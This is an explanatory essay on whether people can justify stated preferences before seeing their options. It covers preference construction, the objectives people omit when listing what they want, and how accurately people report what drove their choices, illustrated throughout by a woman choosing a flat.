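# Whether people can justify their stated preferences before seeing the options, and what that means for eliciting values

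## What it means to state, explain and justify a preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want or value when asked. Economists collect stated preferences to put a price on cleaner air, doctors ask patients for theirs before a treatment, and companies that train AI systems collect them in large numbers. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express preferences or values. People are often asked for their preferences, and often for their reasons too, before they have seen the options. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied how well people can give reasons at that point, and how much of what they said still holds once they see the options.

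Suppose Ruth is moving to a new city, and a letting agent asks what she wants in a flat before she has viewed any. She says she wants a short commute above all, then a low rent, and some natural light if she can get it. These features, with the importance she gives them, are her criteria. When the agent asks why, Ruth says that in her last job she spent two hours a day on trains and came home too tired to see anyone. A week later she views two flats and takes the bright one with the long commute.

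Ruth may have been wrong about herself when she spoke to the agent. She may also have changed her mind at the viewing, or made a choice she will regret.

### Stated preference, revealed preference and considered value

A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want. Ruth revealed a preference for the bright flat when she took it over the other one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The entry treats a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares one thing with another.

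Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour. They defend the opposite view, mentalism, on which preferences are real though unobservable, much as electrons are. A behaviourist can hardly ask whether Ruth can justify her preference before the viewing, because she hasn't chosen anything yet. Choices also need interpreting. If Ruth took the bright flat because she wrongly believed that someone had already rented the other, her choice reveals very little about which she liked better.

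In the strict sense, a preference compares one thing with another. "I want light" evaluates only one thing, so it is not yet a preference. Most of what people say before they see options has this form. The agent cannot work out from "I want light" how many extra minutes on a train Ruth would accept for a south-facing window.

A considered value is what a person would endorse after adequate information and reflection, though theories disagree about what counts as adequate. It can differ from both what the person says and what they choose. By February, Ruth may have decided on reflection that evenings with friends matter more to her than sun in the kitchen. In that case, her answer to the agent was closer to her considered value than the lease she signed. But the lease could just as easily be closer, because she may have learned something about herself by standing in a bright room that she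 could not have learned from a list.

### Explaining a preference and justifying it

Explaining a preference means saying what caused it, while justifying it means saying what supports it. Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Most contemporary work on the subject starts from this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016).

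Ruth's two hours a day on trains could both explain and justify her putting commuting at the top of her list. But suppose she put it there because the agent had opened the conversation by praising the new rail line. Her explanation would then be wrong, or at least incomplete, but her justification would still hold, because two hours a day is a real burden whatever brought it to mind. The agent's remark was a cause of her answer but not one of her reasons for it. It is just as common for a reason to explain a choice well but do little to justify it. For example, Ruth might accurately report that she fell for a flat because the stairwell smelled like her old school.

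"Why?" can ask for an explanation or a justification, and people who ask it rarely say which they mean. The difference matters for what someone can do before seeing the options. Before seeing any flats, Ruth can justify wanting a short commute in general, since that requires only some knowledge of trains and of her own evenings, but she cannot justify preferring one flat to another.

### Four tests of coherence

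When someone asks whether a person's stated preference hangs together with their reasons and their conduct, they may have any of four tests in mind:

- Agreement: the reasons support the preference.
- Stability: the answer recurs when someone asks again.
- Prediction: the answer forecasts what the person chooses.
- Causal accuracy: the reasons are what moved the choice.

Ruth's answer passes the test of agreement, since long train journeys are a good reason to want a short commute. If she repeats it word for word when the agent rings the next day, it also passes the test of stability. It fails the test of prediction, and if she chose because of the light, it fails the test of causal accuracy too.

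People can also pass and fail these tests in other combinations. Suppose a tenant always says he wants a low rent because he is saving money, and always takes the cheapest flat on offer. He is actually drawn to the neighbourhood where his friends live, which happens to be cheap, but he has not noticed this. He passes every test except causal accuracy, and nobody will find out until a cheaper flat comes up on the other side of town. Someone whose wants change from week to week may name the true cause of each choice but never give the same answer twice. Another person may predict their own choice perfectly but give a reason that does not support it.

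Which failure matters depends on how the answer will be used. A landlord who wants to fill a building needs only predictive accuracy. Causal accuracy matters more to anyone who wants to apply a preference in new circumstances, because an answer that predicts well for the wrong reason stops predicting well when circumstances change. Stability is the easiest of the four to check but the least informative on its own, because a person can make the same mistake repeatedly.

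### Weights and scores

Decision analysts often represent an evaluation with a weighted additive model. Each option gets a score on each feature, each feature gets an attribute weight (how much that feature counts in the person's evaluation), and the value of the option is the sum of the products:

V = sum of (weight × score)

Here the scores run from 0 to 10, and the weights add up to 1. A higher score is always better, so a high score for rent means a low rent.

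| | Light | Commute | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A, scores | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat B, scores | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Weights Ruth stated beforehand | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weights that act at the viewing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the weights Ruth stated beforehand, flat A scores 1.8 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 5.3 and flat B scores 0.8 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 6.6, so B wins. With the weights she applies at the viewing, A scores 5.4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 7.2 and B scores 2.4 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 5.2, so A wins. Only the weights differ between the two calculations.

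A smaller change is enough to reverse the result. If Ruth keeps commute and rent in their stated proportion of five to three and gives light a larger share, A overtakes B once the weight on light passes about 0.37. Arithmetic can't determine which weights are right, because that depends on whether the aim is to forecast her choice or to serve her considered values.

The model simplifies by letting a good score on one feature make up for a bad score on another at a constant rate. This works fairly well for light and rent, but not for a flat without heating. The model also obscures how a weight depends on each feature's scale. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends swing weighting, which takes account of the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion as well as the criterion's general importance. Ruth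 gave rent a weight of 0.3, but these two flats differ by only one point on rent, against five on light and four on commute. If an analyst rescales each feature so that the worse of the two flats on that feature gets 0 and the better gets 10, the same trade-offs give weights of about 0.30 for light, 0.61 for commute and 0.09 for rent.

So a weight means little without a range, and before the viewing Ruth has to guess the range. If she pictured journeys of ten to ninety minutes, and every flat the agent has turns out to be about half an hour from work, commuting can stop affecting her decision without any change in what she cares about. The scales in the table don't change, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is a real change in what counts.

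Such changes also occur outside invented examples. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, analysed six datasets in which people evaluated snack foods one at a time and also chose between them in pairs. Models that held the importance of each attribute constant across the two tasks fitted the choices, response times and confidence reports worse than models that let it vary. Choosing a snack is very different from choosing a flat, but the foods were the same in both tasks, so the weights can shift without new information about the options.

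### Do people retrieve preferences or construct them?

The table applies only if Ruth had weights of some kind when the agent first asked, and many researchers doubt this. In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe an article of faith in their field: people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and careful questioning can bring them out, so elicitation is a neutral tool. The rival idea is the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering instead of retrieving it from memory.

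In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic illustrates three views of values with a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, as if values, like body temperature, exist and can be measured with some error. The second calls them as they are, as if people know their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic agrees with him. When a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one about a home, people do not read their preferences off a master list.

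In the best-known study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Their preferences were not stable across two ways of asking what is, in theory, the same question.

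The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, using real incentives and controls for thirteen possible flaws, but they found the reversals again. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about 90% of the reversals to the form of the question and the other 10% to circular preferences. The form of the question probably matters because a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts to be won. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In terms of the additive model, changing the form of the question changes the weights.

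The trade-offs people state can also fail to predict their choices. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, respondents chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that a direct choice encourages people to go by the most important feature, which is easy to defend, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade the features off.

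In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson grants that construction often plays an important part in preferences, but argues that much of the evidence reflects a narrower problem, that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs and so rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper may pick the medium pillow because it sits between soft and firm, without knowing whether she will sleep well on it. In their commentary *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift summarise Simonson's charge that researchers overstated construction by using methods that make such effects likely, at the expense of realism. Simonson holds that inherent preferences are common and important, and that some lie dormant until people encounter the right option. If he is right, Ruth already had a taste for light, but the agent's question didn't bring it out.

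Bettman, Luce and Payne, in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), reply that constructed preferences can be stable, and that it is unclear what "inherent" means. Their point about stability is a good one, because somebody who builds an answer from the same materials by the same method will get the same answer each time. Repetition therefore cannot show that the answer was stored. Consistency under training cannot show this either. Preference reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but the practice may have either uncovered an existing preference or produced a new one.

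The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases in which a person cannot yet rank two options: observation and reflection would lead to exactly one ranking, could lead to any of several, or would lead to none. This distinction makes the dispute more exact. People who think preferences are retrieved expect most cases to have one resolution, while those who think preferences are constructed expect several, with the wording of the question helping to decide between them.

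A middle position seems the most plausible. As Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) put it in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people build specific preferences out of more basic values, and they look for cues in their surroundings as they do so. Ruth's wish to see her friends in the evening may well be old and firm. The figure of 0.5 for commuting is different because it expresses a trade-off, and even Simonson concedes that people struggle with trade-offs.

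The choice of view has practical consequences for whoever asks the questions. Disciplines differ in what they assume is there to elicit, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into an answer, as Fischhoff observes in *Value Elicitation* (1991). In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude more firmly that designers of surveys that price environmental goods should work as architects of a defensible value rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. On that view, an agent who questions Ruth about flats is partly responsible for what she says.

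### The order of events

Ruth's search has five steps: the agent asks, Ruth explains, she sees the options, she chooses, and she justifies the choice. When the agent asks, she can rely only on her memory and the agent's wording. Putting her reasons into words may itself change what she wants. When she views the flats, she learns the ranges and trade-offs she previously had to guess, and when she chooses, she can test her prediction for the first time. By the time a friend asks why she took the flat, Ruth knows far more about it than she told the agent, but she has also signed a lease, and the reasons people give after a choice may come partly from wanting to defend it.

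## What people leave out when asked to list what they want

An agent who asks Ruth what she wants before any viewing is following well-known professional advice. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, argues that people should set out what they care about before they look at alternatives, which he calls value-focused thinking. He thinks most people instead find some alternatives first, then think up criteria for choosing between them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he defines values as principles for evaluating how desirable any possible alternative or consequence is. Alternatives matter only as means to achieve values, so values should come first, though a person may go back and forth between the two.

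Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards. People who draw up alternative standards usually focus on the concentrations of various pollutants. If they asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs, and could judge each standard by its effects on all three.

Keeney calls each item on such a list an objective, meaning something a person wants to achieve by making the decision. His 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* describes several ways for interviewers to draw objectives out, such as asking for a wish list that ignores all constraints or asking what makes a very bad alternative so bad. The interviewer then asks why each objective matters, to separate means objectives, which serve other objectives, from fundamental ones, which matter for their own sake. Ruth's short commute is a means objective, since she wants it so that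 she can spend evenings with friends. An agent who learns this might also show her a flat on her friends' street.

In *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999), Leon had two groups list objectives for the same decision, one starting from values and the other from alternatives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney report in *Generating Objectives* (2008) that starting from values gave a more inclusive picture of the decision.

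But a more inclusive list may still have large gaps, and Keeney's method depends on a nearly complete one. Keeney (2021) describes stated values as collectively defining everything a business cares about in a decision. That can be true only if people can think of what they care about when asked. Bond and colleagues note that researchers had generally assumed anyone who knew enough about the subject could do this.

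Benjamin Franklin wrote to Joseph Priestley in 1772 that hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons for and against are never all in mind at once. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2016) describe a theory of judgement in which a consideration's effect on an evaluation depends on how likely the person is to notice or recall it and how relevant they think it is. A highly relevant consideration can therefore have no effect if it doesn't come to mind.

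### Listing objectives and recognising them

Keeney himself helped test the assumption about memory. In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to write down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then showed each person a master list of about thirty possible objectives and asked them to tick all that were relevant. People matched their written objectives to the ticked ones, then ranked or rated the ticked ones by importance. The researchers counted a ticked objective as self-generated if the person had matched it to something they wrote, and as recognised otherwise.

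In the first study, 62 full-time MBA students completed the task correctly. All of them had already chosen a business school but imagined that they had not. On average, they wrote down 7.4 objectives and then ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. They had written down only 6.0 of those 13.6 themselves, which is fewer than 7.4 partly because some of what they wrote matched nothing on the list. They had left out an average of four of the ten objectives they ranked as most important. Of the students, 71% left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% left out the most important one.

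Lack of effort does not seem to explain what the students left out. If it did, those who wrote the least should have recognised the most, and the researchers found no such pattern. Almost all the students also wrote down some objectives that they later left out of their top ten, so they had not stopped after the essentials.

Because the students ranked their objectives just after seeing which ones they had missed, they might also have favoured their own ideas to look competent, or overrated the missed ones after noticing how many there were. In the second study, executive MBA students picked their top ten on the day and ranked them about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of. The gaps were larger, with 79% missing at least one of their top five and 35% missing the most important one. The average rank, where 1 is the most important, was 5.8 for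 recognised objectives and 5.1 for self-generated ones.

In the third study, first-year MBA students facing a real decision, the choice of a summer internship, had a week to think about their objectives. They got a reminder partway through and were encouraged to consult other people. They still missed about half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average and those they had listed themselves 7.4.

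| Decision | People | Ticked as relevant | Self-generated | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Keeney had seen something similar among executives at Seagate Software, a new company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. He began helping the company in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them to think about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers, and then sent each of them a written list to correct and extend. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but each executive named an average of 14 (36%), and only one named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company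 wanted to achieve.

The Seagate case involves higher stakes than the experiments, but it is weaker evidence about memory. The executives endorsed the list as a group and did not tick items one by one. An executive may also remember an objective but leave it out because it is a colleague's job.

### Did the master list remind people or influence them?

Perhaps the students picked up new objectives from the master list rather than recognising ones they had forgotten. Survey researchers know that lists change answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When voters answered in their own words, 35% named the economy, but 58% chose it when they heard it among five options, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, favour open questions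 partly because a set of answers can draw people's attention to options that would not otherwise stand out to them.

The extra 23 points could include both voters who needed reminding and voters who settled for a plausible option, and the poll cannot separate them. The list also suppressed other answers, since 43% of people who answered freely named something other than the five issues, compared with 8% of people who heard the list.

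Bond and colleagues reply that their participants were anonymous and so had little reason to tick objectives just to appear thorough. People who did so would also be unlikely to rate those objectives as highly important later. In the internship study, the researchers planted an objective that had not been on the master list, "allows me to mentor other employees", and the students rated it only 2.9 on average, so they were not rating everything highly. The students also matched objectives generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

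These replies show that people sincerely considered the recognised objectives important once they had read them, but not that they held those objectives beforehand. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may agree at once and rate it highly without having given it any weight until then. The planted objective does not settle whether people already held the others, because nobody had ticked it, and people naturally rate what they have ticked above what they have not. If people construct preferences as they answer, they may well construct some while reading a master list.

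A high rating also does not prove that an objective would affect a choice. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring an attribute's importance and found a lack of validity among them. They propose that different methods measure different dimensions of importance.

The number of omissions also depends on how finely the researchers divide the master list. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. Someone who had written "good for my career" had arguably covered all three, but got credit for all three only by matching that answer to each one. The researchers also did not separate means objectives from fundamental ones, so some of the missing objectives may have been means to ends that people had already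 listed. The finding that people leave out about half of their objectives is therefore a rough estimate.

### Thinking too narrowly and thinking too shallowly

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the causes of these omissions and ways to reduce them. They distinguish thinking too narrowly from thinking too shallowly. People think too narrowly when they consider only some kinds of objective, as Ruth would if she listed only practical matters and never imagined spending a Sunday in the flat. People think too shallowly when they stop too soon within the kinds they do consider, as Ruth would if, thinking about money, she named the rent but forgot the heating bills.

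In a preliminary survey, students listed their objectives for buying a poster, saw a master list, and then explained why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described thinking too shallowly. These were only the students' own accounts, so the researchers also reanalysed the 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories, which for the internships included professional skills and psychological benefits. If narrow thinking played no part, people should have generated about the same proportion of their objectives in every category.

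Students' objectives were spread unevenly across categories. In the first of the 2008 studies, students generated an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, where an even spread would have given 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst, where an even spread would have given 1.36. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had generated, and that number depends partly on luck. Students also missed objectives in their best category, which is what shallow thinking would produce.

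### Which prompts help

Bond and colleagues first tested whether category names help people think of objectives they left out. Twenty doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added 4.5 more when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But they might have added these without the headings, simply because they had a second chance to think.

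In the next experiment, 158 MBA students had only one attempt. Those who saw category names from the start wrote down more objectives than those who saw blank lines, 12.7 against 9.2. Yet both groups then recognised an average of 7.9 on the master list that they had missed, so the category names seem to have made the lists more specific but no more complete. A third group, which saw four sample objectives, recognised 10.8. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. If the agent offers Ruth "a short commute, for example", she may find it harder to think of light.

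The last experiment compared six prompts for getting people to add to their lists. A class of 295 MBA students first wrote down an average of 6.39 objectives each for choosing an internship, and each student then received one of the prompts. The simplest was a request to review the list and add anything missing. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that most can find more with further thought.

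| Prompt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Warning people that their lists were probably missing something made the greatest difference. Those who were warned usually found more objectives, while most of those who only reviewed their lists thought they had finished. Students also added more when asked for a higher number, although those asked for nine added only about five on average. Once students had seen the warning, giving them category names did not reliably help further. Having already made the decision did not help either, since students who had chosen an internship initially listed about as many objectives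 as those who were still choosing (6.22 and 6.55).

This experiment is better evidence against suggestion than anything in the 2008 studies, because the students added these objectives before they saw a master list. Being asked for nine more could have led them to invent some, but on average they rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, at 7.23 against 7.28. However, the warning had also told them that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list, which may have influenced the ratings. The dissertation study had no such warning, and the students there rated their added objectives 7.3 about a week later, against 7.7 for the originals. People therefore probably hold important objectives that they fail to mention when first asked, even if the master lists exaggerate how many.

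Prompts worked less well for people planning real wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) worked with 71 stakeholders in five decisions. When the stakeholders brainstormed alone, they came up with only 3.3 objectives on average. The researchers tried category names, an exercise in taking other people's perspectives, and a master list, but they did not test a warning. Only the master list helped substantially, raising the average to 12. The most effective aid may therefore also be the one most likely to suggest objectives that people did not already have.

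Bond and colleagues address this partly by advising people to list objectives alone first, then try to roughly double the number, and consult a ready-made list only at the end. An interviewer who records each step can later tell which objectives a person thought of unaided.

### What an omission does to a recommendation

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their 2008 studies offer no direct evidence that omissions make decisions worse. The weighted additive model shows how they could. Suppose Ruth forgets to mention light, and the agent gives her two remaining criteria, commute and rent, a weight of 0.5 each. With the same scores as before, the two flats come out as follows:

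Flat A: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 5) = 4.5

Flat B: (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 6) = 7.0

The agent recommends flat B, which now leads by 2.5 points. Ruth's original weights, which included light at 0.2, also favoured B, but only by 1.3 points. Leaving light out is the same as giving it a weight of zero and sharing its weight among the other criteria. If light matters enough to Ruth, flat A is the better choice.

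An omission is harder to detect than a wrong weight. Analysts often check a recommendation by varying the weights to see whether the winner changes. Here, flat B scores higher on both commute and rent, so it wins however the agent weights them. The recommendation looks robust even though it ignores the feature on which flat A is better.

The omission does no harm if every flat is equally bright, and Ruth may notice the light herself if she views both flats. But she cannot notice it if the agent uses her list to decide which flats to show her and leaves A out. Bond and colleagues warn that statistical models of choice have the same problem, because a model that uses only the features people report as important will often lack some that matter to them.

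## How accurately people report what drove their choices

Even if Ruth thinks of everything that matters to her before she meets the agent, she still has to say how much each feature counts, and the agent can rely on her answer only if she knows. Researchers have mostly studied this ability through tests of causal accuracy, in which people say what drove a choice they have just made. If people often fail these tests while the choice is fresh in their minds, there is little reason to trust what they say about choices they have yet to make.

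### The case against self-reports

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They accepted that people know their mental contents, such as their sensations, feelings and plans, but thought that people easily mistake these contents for processes. For example, an acquaintance of theirs said he knew exactly how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this didn't explain how he had recalled his uncle's surname.

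Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own behaviour with theories, mostly shared within their culture, about what usually causes what. If someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, he may answer that he liked the people there. They suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that nobody he strongly disliked was there. His answer may well be right. On this account, people report causes accurately when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, but not otherwise.

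The best-known evidence comes from a bargain store outside Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the two researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, though almost nobody noticed. Wilson reports in *Knowing Why*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, that 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. People explained their choices by the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked.

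The one exception was a woman who was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about order effects. She said the position of the pairs had probably influenced her. But she had chosen the second pair from the left, so she was probably applying a theory too.

The shoppers were confabulating, which means they sincerely explained their choices but did not identify what caused them. People can also name causes that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

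In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Students who saw the cold version said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, but in fact their dislike of him had affected how they judged those traits.

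Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies are a poor guide to how often people misreport causes in everyday life. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, since most of the influences they had expected to find made no difference.

### Could a stranger do as well?

A person with a good theory of what drives choices could correctly report an influence without looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting people as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than observers working from a general description of the situation.

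Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested how accurately people report what influenced their judgements. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre, and independently varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. This let them calculate the real average effect of each fact. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each fact had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

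| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what should count. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were largely unrelated to the real effects but closely matched what the observers guessed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories.

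If they are right, the agent could learn almost as much about what drives Ruth's choice by asking her neighbour as by asking Ruth herself. But they allow for exceptions. A man may know that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back, for example, and so explain his reaction to one better than an observer could. Ruth's memory of two hours a day on trains gives her the same kind of advantage in explaining her dislike of commuting, even if she has no view of how she makes decisions.

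### Objections to the argument

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

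The correlations in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Each compares averages for only five facts, and they can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her, because the researchers could measure the effects only by comparing groups of readers who had seen different files.

John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), objected to using observers because they thought the similarity between participants and observers confounded the test. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader may notice that the applicant's credentials impressed her, while an observer only guesses that they would. Equal accuracy in the two groups is therefore hard to interpret, although it would be informative if the participants were clearly more accurate.

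Adair and Spinner also suspected that the participants had responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that students may have blamed the noise because they thought they were supposed to, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Other critics doubt that position drove the shoppers' choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. In that case, they were right to deny that they had preferred a pair because of its position, though they did not mention the rule either.

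A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's article suggests why. The shoppers had no good basis for preferring any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Concluding from this that people generally misreport their reasons would be like testing colour vision in dim light. Flats differ in ways that matter to Ruth, so she has reasons to report. The philosopher admits that a fairer experiment would be hard to design, because the researchers would need an independent way of knowing a person's real reasons.

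Two other critiques separate questions that the 1977 article treated as one. In a 1988 review, Peter White distinguished introspective access from the accuracy of causal reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the stockings study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing that their order had affected her choice. This distinction may answer the case against introspection, but it doesn't help a letting agent, who needs to know what will influence Ruth's choice.

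People can also report more when asked better questions. In *Open Minded* (2023), Newell and Shanks argue that people may fail to report a mental process because the question was too vague or because they have already forgotten. In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey finds their evidence surprisingly effective but warns that the two sides need different amounts of evidence, since one success is enough to show that people can report a process, while it takes many failures under varied conditions to suggest that they cannot.

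Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far, according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*. In *Knowing when to ask* (2003), he held that people have access to many of their feelings, and that their reports of these conscious states often predict their behaviour well. He still thought that people had no access to much of their mental activity.

The dispute led to few better experiments for a long time. Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that they knew of no research programme continuing its work.

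### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, estimated how much weight each person gave to different attributes without relying on what the person said. In their first two studies, each person made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, including its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers varied these attributes from one choice to the next so that they could infer how much each one counted from the person's choices. They told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

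Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each one matched what they had done:

- Single attribute: choose by one feature and ignore the rest.
- Equal weights: give the same weight to every feature that counts at all.
- Better or worse: notice which home is better on each feature, but not by how much.

The researchers then fitted six models to each person's choices, looking for the weights and decision rule that made those choices most probable. One was the weighted additive model, with graded weights and scores. The other five used the shortcuts, alone or in combination. The researchers also tested the procedure on simulated people whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

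The main measure of insight was the correlation between a person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Everyone in the first study saw the same set of choices, while each person in the second saw a different set. The third study used real films, which differed in features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. At the end, people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so their choices had at least a small consequence. These three studies included 723 people who made choices, and two more added 421 observers, for a total of 1,144 participants.

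| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| For each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Identified their whole decision rule | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute. They only had to name that attribute to score a perfect 1, and most could. This helped make the averages for homes very high, but the averages fall only slightly when these people are left out. People did worse on films, where only 15% used a single attribute. That difference doesn't explain the gap between homes and films, because the gap remains after the researchers leave these people out.

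People might also score well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When only each person's three most important attributes are included, the correlations are still high for homes, but the one for films is modest.

People knew less about their decision rules. They identified the whole rule two to three times as often as they would have by guessing (about 17% of the time), but more than half were still wrong about at least one shortcut. Such mistakes can matter even when the weights are roughly right. Suppose Ruth says that she weighed light against rent and cared more about light, when she actually just took the brightest flat. The agent would wrongly expect that a big enough discount could persuade her to take a darker one.

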